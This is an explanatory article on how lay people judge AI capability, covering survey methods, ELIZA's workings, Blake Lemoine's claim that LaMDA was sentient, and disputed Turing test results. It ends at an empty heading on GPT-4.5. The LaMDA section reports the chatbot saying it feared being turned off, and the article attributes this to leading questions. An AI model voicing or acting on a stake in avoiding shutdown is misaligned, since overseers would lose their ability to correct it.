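# How the public judges what AI can do, and how those judgments affect the debate on AI safety

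## What counts as a belief about AI capability, and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. Many people know it mainly as a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. Its makers then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions.

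Lay people, meaning those without professional training in AI, whether or not they use it, have to judge AI systems from the outside, based on their own chats, the news, and how the systems do on exams familiar from school or work. People have faced this problem since at least 1966, when the chatbot ELIZA appeared. Their judgments now also matter politically. AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, relies partly on oversight, meaning the rules, testing or supervision that governments and others impose on AI developers and their systems. Most of the voters and legislators who decide how much oversight to demand are lay people.

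### Four opinions that polls often mix

A capability belief is what a person thinks an AI system can do now, or will be able to do by a given date. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) formalizes this as b(x|f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly. The notation is useful mainly because it requires a specific system and task, unlike a general claim such as "AI is very smart."

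Beliefs about what AI can do now and what it will be able to do later need separate questions, because researchers can check only the former today. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,122 US adult citizens, asked about both. It found that 29% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and 44% expected it to be better in a decade. YouGov also asked whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. That is a separate value judgment, since someone who expects AI to write excellent software may still dread the result.

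People's opinions about how AI works are a poor guide to their beliefs about what it can do. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the AI company OpenAI, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, both know in detail how language models learn. *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes their disagreement about what such models can achieve. Sutskever argued that predicting the next word well requires an understanding of the world, and that this understanding has emerged. LeCun, writing with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022, held that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Since experts who agree on the mechanism can disagree this much about its potential, a pollster who finds that a lay person understands the mechanism learns little about what that person expects from a chatbot.

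Mind perception, a separate matter, is how far people credit an entity with thinking (agency) and feeling (experience). It overlaps with anthropomorphism, which is attributing human traits such as intentions to things that are not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that humanlike performance does not necessarily mean a humanlike mind. A person who is sure that a chatbot feels nothing may just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that it cannot do an accountant's job.

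### Too low on one task, too high on another

An inflated belief overestimates what a system can do on a particular task, and a deflated belief underestimates it. Specifying the task is the most important part of both definitions.

Suppose someone expects a model to succeed 70% of the time both at translating business letters and at checking the sums in a budget. If the true rates are 95% for the letters and 45% for the budget, the person underrates the model as a translator by 25 percentage points and overrates it as a checker by the same amount. A survey that asked only for an overall success rate would miss both errors, because the true average is also 70%.

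These errors lead to worse results when people act on them, and the same two beliefs can lead one person to rely on the model too much and another too little. A person who would get either task right 60% of the time believes the model is better at both. Handing both over brings an average success rate of 70%, but handing over only the letters would have brought 77.5%. A more skilled person, who would get either task right 80% of the time, believes the model is worse at both and keeps them. That person succeeds 80% of the time, but would have averaged 87.5% by handing over the letters.

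Some theoretical work reduces all this to one number. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a worker's estimate of how effectively an AI system's scale turns into task performance. "Over-perception" is an estimate above the true value, and "under-perception" is one below it. A single number is reasonable for one kind of task at a time, but applied to AI as a whole, it would show no error in the beliefs of the person in the example.

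Averages mislead partly because AI performance is jagged, meaning that AI does very well on some tasks and badly on others that people would find equally easy or easier. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where small changes in phrasing or formatting can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could not reliably tell the time.

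The unevenness also appears in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company's coding agents, AI programs that carry out multi-step jobs on a computer, are speeding up its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves a finished model to its users. Anyone who had seen the agents only monitor training runs would have expected far too much of them at writing serving code. It is less clear how much of this gap is jaggedness in the strict sense, because serving code may also be harder for people, and the rates come from jobs that OpenAI's researchers chose to delegate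 rather than from a fixed test.

The true rate also changes over time. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Someone who knew the right figure in March and never revised it would have been underestimating the rate by October. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so some of the rise may not reflect greater capability.

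Judging a belief to be inflated therefore requires a reliable, recent estimate of the true rate, and such estimates are becoming harder to get. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities they track are also getting harder to measure. Stanford HAI cites a review that found invalid questions in every benchmark, or standard AI test set, that it covered. The share ranged from 2% in one mathematics set to 42% in GSM8K, a widely used collection of school word problems. With measurements this rough, a five-point gap between belief and benchmark means very little, though a fifty-point gap is probably still meaningful.

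### Polls, and what people take "AI" to mean

Opinion polls are the best way to show how common a belief is and how it is changing, because they ask a representative sample of a population the same questions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), for instance, 48% of US adults said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, although the Center dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026.

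Polls about AI capability have no answer key. Pollsters tend to ask whether AI does a task better or worse than people, so the answer also depends on what the respondent thinks of people. YouGov compared AI with professionals who do the task, while Gallup (2026) compared it with people in general. A respondent can, without contradiction, rank AI above the average person but below a doctor at diagnosing an illness. Asking about each task separately does reveal some of the variation between tasks that a general question hides. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026), 44% rated AI above humans on questions of fact, but only 25% did so on questions that require creativity.

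A bigger difficulty is that people take the word "AI" to mean different things. When Pew Research Center asked people what technology "AI" first brought to mind, 29% named chatbots, 8% named robots and science fiction, and smaller groups named image tools or search engines. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) raises the possibility that respondents who worry about AI decision-making are picturing an autonomous general intelligence rather than the statistical models now in use.

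For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, a question from the polling firm Ipsos. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, others of fitness trackers, search algorithms or something futuristic. Answers differed more sharply by whose lives people had considered. Of those who had thought only about their own lives, 62% saw more benefits, compared with 31% of those who had also thought about society. This evidence is too weak to support Second Raven's conclusion that what respondents had in mind entirely determined the outcome. Respondents weren't assigned a way to think about the question, they described their thinking only after answering, and those who already distrusted AI may simply have been readier to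 bring up society. Still, the result makes it hard to read a percentage about "AI" as people's opinion of any one thing.

Researchers have tried to fix the meaning of "AI" by defining it for respondents. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gave a definition and five examples drawn at random from a list of uses. In a separate question, it randomly varied whether people read about "AI", "robots" or both, to measure the effect of the word itself. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It draws on a survey that switched between "robots/AIs", "LLMs", "chatbots" and other terms, and argues that this variety makes the research more robust. That may be right for general attitudes, since the quirks of any one word tend to average out, but it makes beliefs about capability harder to assess because there is no single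 system against which to check the answers.

### Knowledge questions, paid predictions and experiments

Many "AI literacy" scales ask people to rate their own understanding, while objective tests have right and wrong answers. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduces an objective test and reviews earlier research in which self-rated and actual knowledge were often uncorrelated or only weakly correlated. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also report a mismatch between the two in *How to Assess AI Literacy*. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) defends self-ratings as measures of things such as confidence, and objects only to using them as proof of proficiency. Even a perfect score on an objective test may show only that someone knows how models work, since Sutskever and LeCun would both get full marks despite disagreeing about what AI can do.

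A more direct method is to ask people to predict whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly, check the prediction against the model's answer, and pay them for accuracy. *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023), the public registration of one such experiment, specifies payment by a "binarized scoring rule". In the usual version, the participant states a probability of success, and the chance of winning a fixed prize is one minus the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a participant believes the model has a 70% chance of success. Stating 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the model succeeds and 51% if it fails, or 79% overall given that belief. Stating 100% gives 70% overall, and stating 50% gives 75%. Participants therefore have a reason to think before answering and to report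 what they believe. Vafa and colleagues, by contrast, paid each respondent a flat $2.50 and asked about unnamed, hypothetical models. Their survey is better suited to showing how one answer changes people's expectations of the next than to showing whose predictions about a given product were right.

Predictions can be scored this precisely only on tasks with one checkable answer, which limits the beliefs that can be measured. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) used multiple-choice mathematics problems and ChatGPT 3.5, and Dreyfuss and Raux caution that the results do not describe the best models. Their laboratory participants came from Prolific, an online pool of paid volunteers, so the averages may not hold for a whole country. Predictions about future AI also cannot be scored until the date they concern, such as 2036.

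Polls and prediction tasks describe beliefs. To find out what causes them, researchers run experiments that randomly assign people to read or see different versions of something. If the groups then differ by more than chance would produce, the difference can be attributed to what the researchers varied. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports that describing language models as companions affects which mental capacities people attribute to them. Researchers often vary several things at once, however. In one experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave the AI a name, a typewriter effect and descriptions in the active voice, and removed every humanlike feature in the comparison condition, so the result does not isolate the effect of the name. An experiment that finds a change in belief within an hour of a message also does not show how long the change lasts, or how many people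 encounter such messages outside the study.

With enough data and enough ways to analyse it, some result will look impressive by chance. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. One plan on the registry AsPredicted specifies that the researchers will query the model GPT-4o 100 times for each question and average the results, which defines "the AI's answer" in advance. Raux's entry lists 29 November 2023 as the start of the intervention but has a citation date of 6 December. The plan may still have come first, because a registry may publish an entry some days after the researcher files it, but only a filing date earlier than the data would confirm this.

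### Why the beliefs might matter for oversight

Overestimating AI could raise or lower support for oversight, and so could underestimating it. Someone who overestimates AI may want strict rules because they fear nobody can control it, or may trust it so much that they see rules as an obstacle. Someone who underestimates it may see nothing worth regulating, or may want regulators to keep a shoddy product out of hospitals. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) claims that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search. If so, the public underestimates the technology, though the claim comes from a company that sells it.

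Mitchell, in The Yale Review, argues that how people picture AI affects which rules seem fitting. The rules for medical devices or car designs are natural models if AI is a tool, while limits on the computing power developers may use for training start to look reasonable if it is an agent that might "go rogue". The argument is plausible, but it concerns how people picture AI more than how often they think it succeeds. The survey evidence has a similar gap. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* tests whether trust and perceived risk predict support for slowing AI development or banning some advanced forms of it, and describes its analysis as exploratory. A belief about what AI can do would affect that model's results only if it changed someone's trust or sense of risk.

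## ELIZA and LaMDA: two chatbots credited with a mind

People who use a chatbot may misjudge its skill at a task, and may also come to believe that it understands them or has feelings. The two best-known cases involve ELIZA and LaMDA. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA and reported that some people who typed to it took it for a human. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it could feel. Anyone can work out by hand how ELIZA produces a sentence, which nobody can do for a system like LaMDA. Working through ELIZA's replies shows how simple a program can be and still give the impression of a mind.

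### How ELIZA produced a reply

ELIZA was a general program that took its keywords and rules from a separate file, which Weizenbaum called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who keeps patients talking by turning their statements back to them. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that he chose this setting because a psychiatrist is free to "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". The program needed no facts about boats, because a patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" will suppose that the therapist has some purpose in asking.

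The paper's sample conversation is with a young woman whose boyfriend has made her come for help. At one point she types "My mother takes care of me." An appendix to Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* contains the whole DOCTOR script, so a reader can follow what the program did next:

1. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right for keywords. "My" is a keyword with a rank of 2. Had the sentence also contained "I" or "perhaps", which have a rank of 0, "my" would have taken priority.
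2. During the same scan it swaps the pronouns, so that "my" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you". The text is now "your mother takes care of you".
3. It tries the patterns under "my" in order. The first pattern requires the word "your" and, somewhere after it, a word that the script tags as a family member. "Mother" has that tag, so the sentence fits, and ELIZA cuts it into parts. The last part is "takes care of you".
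4. This pattern has four reply templates, which ELIZA uses in rotation. It used "Tell me more about your family" a moment ago, when the woman first mentioned her mother. Next in line is "Who else in your family", followed by the last part of the sentence. ELIZA prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

The woman answers "My father", and the next template produces only "YOUR FATHER". Apart from the tag on "mother", none of these steps depends on what a mother is or what taking care of someone involves.

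ELIZA's keyword ranks contain a little knowledge about people. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" above "I" because he thought that someone who says everybody laughs at them usually has a particular person in mind. He gave "computer" a rank of 50, the highest in the script, so mentioning a computer tended to bring a reply such as "Do computers worry you?", whatever else the sentence contained.

When a sentence had no keyword, ELIZA usually fell back on a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It also kept altered copies of earlier sentences in which "my" had been the top keyword, and occasionally printed one of those instead. Late in the sample conversation, the woman types "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The program produced this reply by adding a stock opening to the oldest sentence it had stored, though it reads like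 a therapist's insight. Every other reply in the conversation responds only to the sentence just before it, as Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, so any further continuity comes from the reader.

### What ELIZA's users believed

The evidence about ELIZA's users is much weaker than the evidence about its rules. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that the program was not human, but he did not say how many or what he had told them beforehand. A year later he told the well-known story of his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room.

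Weizenbaum called this an anecdote. It shows that she wanted privacy, which people also want when they write in a diary. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he drew a far stronger conclusion. Berry and Ciston (2024), members of a group that studies ELIZA's history, quote him as writing that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The secretary is again his main example.

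The sample conversation is also weak evidence. Berry and Ciston found earlier versions in the archives, including one from March 1965 in which the woman hopes to get along with her father, not her mother as in the published text. They think Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations for the final version. Users were also told to imagine a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. Weizenbaum admitted that the replies quickly deteriorated when someone did.

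According to Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to be a platform for studying how people interpret what a computer tells them. He outlined experiments on misunderstanding, and asked in print what people would come to believe about the program if they knew it was a machine. He never ran the experiments, which could have provided better evidence of how people interpreted ELIZA. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use the program, with a different script, to study two-party conversation. They remarked that disputes over the computer's supposed intelligence could distract from that work. Team ELIZA's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* identifies printouts from the hospital's experiment as the only known surviving conversations between real people and the program.

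The original code was also out of public view for about 50 years. Most people who thought they were using ELIZA had an imitation, such as the short BASIC version that a hobby magazine printed in 1977. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how enthusiasts found the original in Weizenbaum's archives and got it running on an emulator. Other researchers have entered versions of ELIZA in modern Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell by text alone whether the other party is a machine or a person. Neither kind of work can show what people who used ELIZA at MIT in 1965 believed about it.

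Some of the most enthusiastic reactions to ELIZA came from psychiatrists. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston quote, Weizenbaum remembered psychiatrists around Cambridge as "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for psychiatric use. The psychoanalyst Kenneth Colby proposed using conversational programs with patients, and Weizenbaum answered in 1967 that unsolved technical problems would postpone this for a very long time. If Weizenbaum remembered them correctly, these psychiatrists thought ELIZA was much closer to doing their job than it was, a mistake about capability that didn't require believing it had a mind.

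Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for people's tendency to read understanding into a computer's words. DOCTOR made this mistake hard to notice, because a remark like "Please go on" hid every failure to understand. Weizenbaum thought a useful program had to show when it had failed to understand, and he wrote a newer version of ELIZA that could. When a user gave it the radius of a ball and wanted the area, it asked whether a ball was a circle and then whether it was a sphere, which showed the user what it didn't know.

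### Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a large language model Google trained for conversation. Lemoine worked in the company's Responsible AI organisation and began talking to the system in autumn 2021 to check whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. In April 2022 he sent Google executives a document arguing that it was sentient. In June he took the claim to The Washington Post and published an "interview" that he and a collaborator had conducted with the chatbot.

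This transcript was Lemoine's main evidence. In it, LaMDA produced statements that it was aware of its existence, sometimes felt happy or sad, and had a deep fear of being turned off. Lemoine had compiled the interview from several sessions and edited some of the questions, but he said he had not changed LaMDA's answers.

He had also asked leading questions. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* (Reinecke, Ting and colleagues, 2025) points to one in which he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model that has learned to continue human conversations will tend to go along with such a premise, true or not. The blogger Janelle Shane soon illustrated the problem by interviewing another language model, GPT-3, as if it were a squirrel, and it gave fluent answers about a squirrel's life.

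Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and told him the evidence did not support them. The company put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July, citing its employment and data security policies. Outside researchers mostly agreed with Google about LaMDA. The linguist Emily Bender argued that people had not yet learned to stop imagining a mind behind machine-generated text, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Lemoine's claim nonsense. Others objected that the discussion distracted from more pressing risks (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025).

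The press tied the affair to the Turing test, though Lemoine had not given LaMDA one in the ordinary sense. The Washington Post ran a headline saying that Google's AI had passed a famous test and shown how the test was broken. The judge in a Turing test does not know which party is the machine, but Lemoine knew from the start. He also drew a conclusion about what LaMDA was like inside, which a program could not settle even by fooling every judge.

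Lemoine had studied computer science and tested AI systems for a living, so technical training does not reliably prevent this kind of belief. But one case does not show how common the belief is among engineers. Lemoine also told the Post that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president who looked into Lemoine's claims and rejected them, may be a more informative case. He had himself written that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent when he conversed with LaMDA. His expertise seems to have affected what he concluded from that feeling more than whether he had it.

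### Why people see a mind in a chatbot

Weizenbaum's explanation was that users supply the background knowledge and insight that would make a reply sensible, then credit the program with them. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA in the late 1960s, had already run an experiment that supports part of this. He had people ask a supposed counsellor serious personal questions through a microphone. The counsellor answered "yes" or "no" at random, yet participants found the answers meaningful and often said they had understood immediately what the counsellor meant.

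Garfinkel saw this as the ordinary effort people put into making sense of one another, not as delusion. His result makes it unsurprising that people could make sense of ELIZA, which at least reused their own words. But his participants thought a human was answering them, so the experiment cannot explain why people would credit a machine with a mind when they know it is a machine.

The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that anthropomorphism depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how strongly a person wants to understand and predict the thing they are dealing with, and how much the person needs social contact. A chatbot's conversation brings humans to mind, its behaviour is hard to predict, and some of its users are lonely.

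Later experiments by the same psychologists supported the theory's claims about prediction and contact. People credited gadgets with more of a mind when the gadgets behaved unpredictably, and so did lonelier people. Another group found the link with loneliness again in 2016, and reminding people of a close relationship weakened the tendency. But much of this research used things like alarm clocks, which give few human cues. With a fluent chatbot, the conversation alone may be enough to give the impression of a mind, whatever the user's mental state.

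According to the "computers are social actors" account, which the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s, people can treat a computer socially without believing it has a mind. In one of their experiments, people who had just worked with a computer rated its performance more kindly when they entered the rating on that computer than when they used a different one. This looked like politeness, but participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass argued that cues such as language trigger social habits before people reflect on what they are dealing with.

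On that view, Weizenbaum's secretary may have asked for privacy out of habit, and her request is not evidence of what she believed. The view explains Lemoine less well, because he stated his belief, argued for it over several months and lost his job. Epley and his colleagues offer an explanation for sincere beliefs like his, but their theory can be made to fit almost any case after the fact, and nobody measured how lonely Lemoine was, or how keen to predict LaMDA, before he started talking to it.

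Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and reported in 2023 that people no longer showed this courtesy to a desktop computer. She suggested that the effect may occur only with technology that is new to its users. If she is right, some of the social behaviour people now show towards chatbots could also fade, although chatbots converse far more convincingly than desktop computers did in the 1990s.

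Reinecke and colleagues add that humans may have evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking the wind in the grass for a lion does little harm, while mistaking a lion for the wind can be fatal. They cite a virtual-reality experiment in which participants searched a forest for other beings, although it contained none. Participants who were told that the chance of meeting one was 95% "saw" more beings than those who were told it was 5%, and this expectation mattered more than whether the forest was misty.

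Lemoine's leading question suggests that he, too, found what he expected. But unlike a walker peering into mist, a chatbot user can see the text clearly and has to decide what produced it. Experiments that give people different descriptions of an AI system are a closer test of how expectations affect that judgment.

Reinecke and colleagues have stronger evidence for their other suggestion, that conversation is itself a cue to agency. In one experiment, an adult talked to a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. Infants aged 12 to 13 months then treated the box as an agent, following its "gaze" when it turned. If turn-taking is enough to make a one-year-old see an agent, DOCTOR's success is easier to explain. But adults need not believe what the cue suggests, as Agüera y Arcas's rejection of Lemoine's claims shows.

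### Surveys of belief in AI consciousness

Whether an AI system could be conscious is a separate question from why people think that one is, and it remains open. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what consciousness is and how to detect it. Lemoine's transcript could not have settled the question, since a model trained on human writing can produce talk of feelings whether or not it has any. Because there is no established answer to check survey responses against, it would be a mistake to call the public's views on AI consciousness inflated or deflated, as one can with beliefs about how well an AI system translates.

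The results of these surveys depend heavily on the wording. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate, on a scale of 1 to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of subjective experience. In the results, published in 2024, 67% attributed at least some possibility of it to ChatGPT. Any rating above 1 counted towards that figure, so it doesn't show that a majority believed ChatGPT was conscious.

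Frequent users of ChatGPT gave higher ratings. Either using it encourages the belief, or people inclined to the belief use it more. Reinecke and colleagues cite a study in which brief exposure to ChatGPT increased mind perception, so using it probably does encourage the belief to some extent.

Dreksler and colleagues asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults, along with 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They told respondents that a system with subjective experience has its own point of view, from which it perceives things and can feel, for example, pleasure or pain. The median respondent in each group gave these probabilities that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given date, or never:

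| | 2024 | 2034 | 2100 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | 5% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| AI researchers | 1% | 25% | 70% | 10% |

These figures conflict less with the earlier 67% than they seem to. Since the median was 5%, at least half of the public sample put the chance at 5% or higher, and so attributed "some possibility" of experience to AI. The public's average for 2024 was 16%, far above the median, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The same is true of the researchers, whose average was 12%.

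The two groups' overall forecasts did not differ significantly, although the public put a higher probability on "never". This agreement is only weak evidence that the public is right, because publishing in AI does not make someone an expert on consciousness. Both groups gave a median probability of 60% that anyone would be able to tell if an AI system had experiences.

The public and the researchers disagreed more about which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI system would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but no task on the list got that answer from most of the researchers. Someone who shares the public's view and is confident that today's AI feels nothing has a reason to conclude that it cannot do these jobs, however well it performs. People who see something humanlike in a chatbot may instead overestimate what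 it can do. Reinecke and colleagues cite a study in which participants who held more anthropomorphic beliefs about a simulated language model also found it more trustworthy, though this correlation doesn't show which came first.

Dreksler and colleagues found that 66% of the public wanted governments to immediately regulate AI systems with subjective experience, compared with 41% of the researchers. 59% of the public thought that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience. Most respondents doubted that such systems existed yet, so these answers are a poor guide to how people would want governments to treat a chatbot that they merely find lifelike.

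## Eugene Goostman and GPT-4.5: two claims to have passed the Turing test

Weizenbaum's secretary and Lemoine both knew that they were talking to a machine, whereas the judge in a Turing test has to work out whether they are. The test is probably the best-known test of AI outside the field, so news that a program has passed it could easily change what lay people think AI can do. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. In 2025 two cognitive scientists announced that OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 had passed. The judges' votes don't support the first claim. The second is much better supported, but it is only about passing for human in a short chat, and many people think the test measures more than that.

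### Turing's game and the 30% figure

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a game in which an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then imagined a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

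Turing's standard is a comparison, and he did not attach a number to it. In the version researchers now usually treat as standard, a machine and a person each try to convince a judge that they are the human. A judge who cannot tell them apart but has to pick one as the human will pick the machine half the time, so 50% is the natural reference point.

The 30% figure comes from a later part of the paper, where Turing predicted how far computers would have come by about 2000. He expected that an average interrogator would then have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes, and so would be wrong at least 30% of the time. A machine that only just met this forecast would still lose most of its games.

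### Eugene Goostman at the Royal Society

The 2014 test took place at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June, the second day being the 60th anniversary of Turing's death. *Can machines think?* (2015), by the organisers Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, describes the format. Each of the 30 judges met each of the five chatbots once. In each round a judge had five minutes to type to a chatbot and a hidden person, side by side on a split screen. The judges knew that each pair contained one human and one machine, but they could mark either party as human, machine or unsure.

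Eugene posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine. Its lead developer, Vladimir Veselov, said that a boy of that age could claim to know anything but wouldn't be expected to know everything. The foreign persona also excused odd English. The program often changed the subject, in many cases by asking about the judge's job or home town. When one judge asked what it had eaten for breakfast, Eugene complained about "the third degree" and soon asked her occupation. She marked Eugene as human and the woman on the other half of the screen as a machine. Warwick and Shah suggest this was because the woman's answers were a bit dull.

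The university's press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), said that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time, and that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges. It called Eugene a "supercomputer", which the university later corrected to "computer programme".

Many news outlets repeated the claim. The headline of BBC News' *Computer AI passes Turing test in 'world first'* put only the last two words in quotation marks, though the opening line used the more careful wording "is said to have passed". The Washington Post called the event a "landmark trial", according to a Knight Science Journalism roundup. The Verge had changed its headline by the following day, and New Atlas (2014) reworded its story on 10 June because of the controversy. The BBC kept its headline through at least one revision two weeks later.

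### How the judges voted

The claim that Eugene convinced 33% of the judges that it was human does not match the votes. Warwick and Shah published the ten conversations behind the figure, with each judge's verdict. Six of the 30 judges, or 20%, marked Eugene as human. The organisers also counted four who were unsure, because they had not identified Eugene as a machine. Four of the six who marked Eugene as human also marked the real person as human, even though they knew that one of the two was a machine. Only two judges mistook Eugene for the person and the person for the machine.

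If "unsure" counts in the machine's favour, a machine that stayed silent throughout the test could in theory pass. The organisers themselves pointed this out in a second paper, *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015). During the same event, another chatbot, Cleverbot, sent no replies in one conversation, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge was unsure about it, so Cleverbot scored a point.

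Even if the count of ten is correct, 30 judges are too few to measure a rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. One standard version, the Wilson interval, includes every true rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/30). For 10 out of 30, the interval runs from about 19% to 51%. For the six judges who actually marked Eugene as human, it runs from about 10% to 37%.

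So the result could not have shown that Eugene's true rate was above 30%, even if Turing had made that the pass mark. If Eugene had fooled one fewer judge, it would have scored exactly 30%, and the pass mark in the press release was more than 30%. Eugene was also the best of five entrants, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's ability. The runner-up, Elbot, scored 27%.

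### Objections to the 2014 claim

Critics quickly pointed out that 30% was a forecast. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a Harvard blog post whose author had written a book about the test, argues that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance. It also cites one of the judges, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, who estimated that delays and the split screen left time for an average of only four or five exchanges with each party.

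Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports similar objections from Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher there. Shanahan added that presenting Eugene as a 13-year-old Ukrainian bent the rules, because it excused the program's limited ability to communicate. According to the same page, a program called PARRY had already passed by such lenient criteria in 1972. PARRY reportedly fooled 48% of psychiatrists into thinking it was a person with schizophrenia.

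Warwick and Shah conceded in their second paper that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction. They defended the 30% mark on the grounds that he gave no other numbers for the game. Turing's later remark that the machine would have to fool a "considerable portion" of a jury of non-experts gives them some support, since that sounds less demanding than fooling half of them. But he did not say how large a portion he meant, and a judge who ticks "unsure" has hardly been fooled.

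The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program some simple questions in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*. When he asked how many legs a camel has, Eugene answered "something between 2 and 4", and it gave the same answer for an ant. Warwick and Shah objected that people who chat with a bot online already know what it is, so they are not taking a Turing test. They also recalled a group of Oxford philosophers who took part in nine tests in 2008 and wrote that spotting the machines had been easy, though the group had been right in only five.

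That is a fair warning against judging the test with hindsight, but it doesn't support the claim that Eugene passed, because any judge at the Royal Society could have asked about camels. Warwick and Shah noticed that the ten conversations contained no factual questions of this kind. The judges who failed to identify Eugene as a machine had mostly made small talk, which suited a program that was good at changing the subject.

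RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014) reports Veselov's view that the program was not a leap forward for artificial intelligence, a more modest assessment than the one in the press release. Warwick and Shah also later insisted that the test measures a machine's ability to communicate and had never been a test of human-level intelligence. On that reading, the 2014 result was a minor one about chatbots, which is not how the university had presented it.

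An earlier claim concerned Cleverbot, which was tested at a festival in Guwahati, India, in September 2011. Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011), summarising a New Scientist story, reported that 59.3% of people judged it to be human. But according to Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test*, people watched 30 conversations and cast 1,334 votes rating how human they seemed on a scale from 0 to 10. If so, 59.3% was probably an average rating that later reports presented as the share of people fooled. At the Royal Society three years later, only 7% of judges failed to identify Cleverbot as a machine.

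### GPT-4.5 against real people

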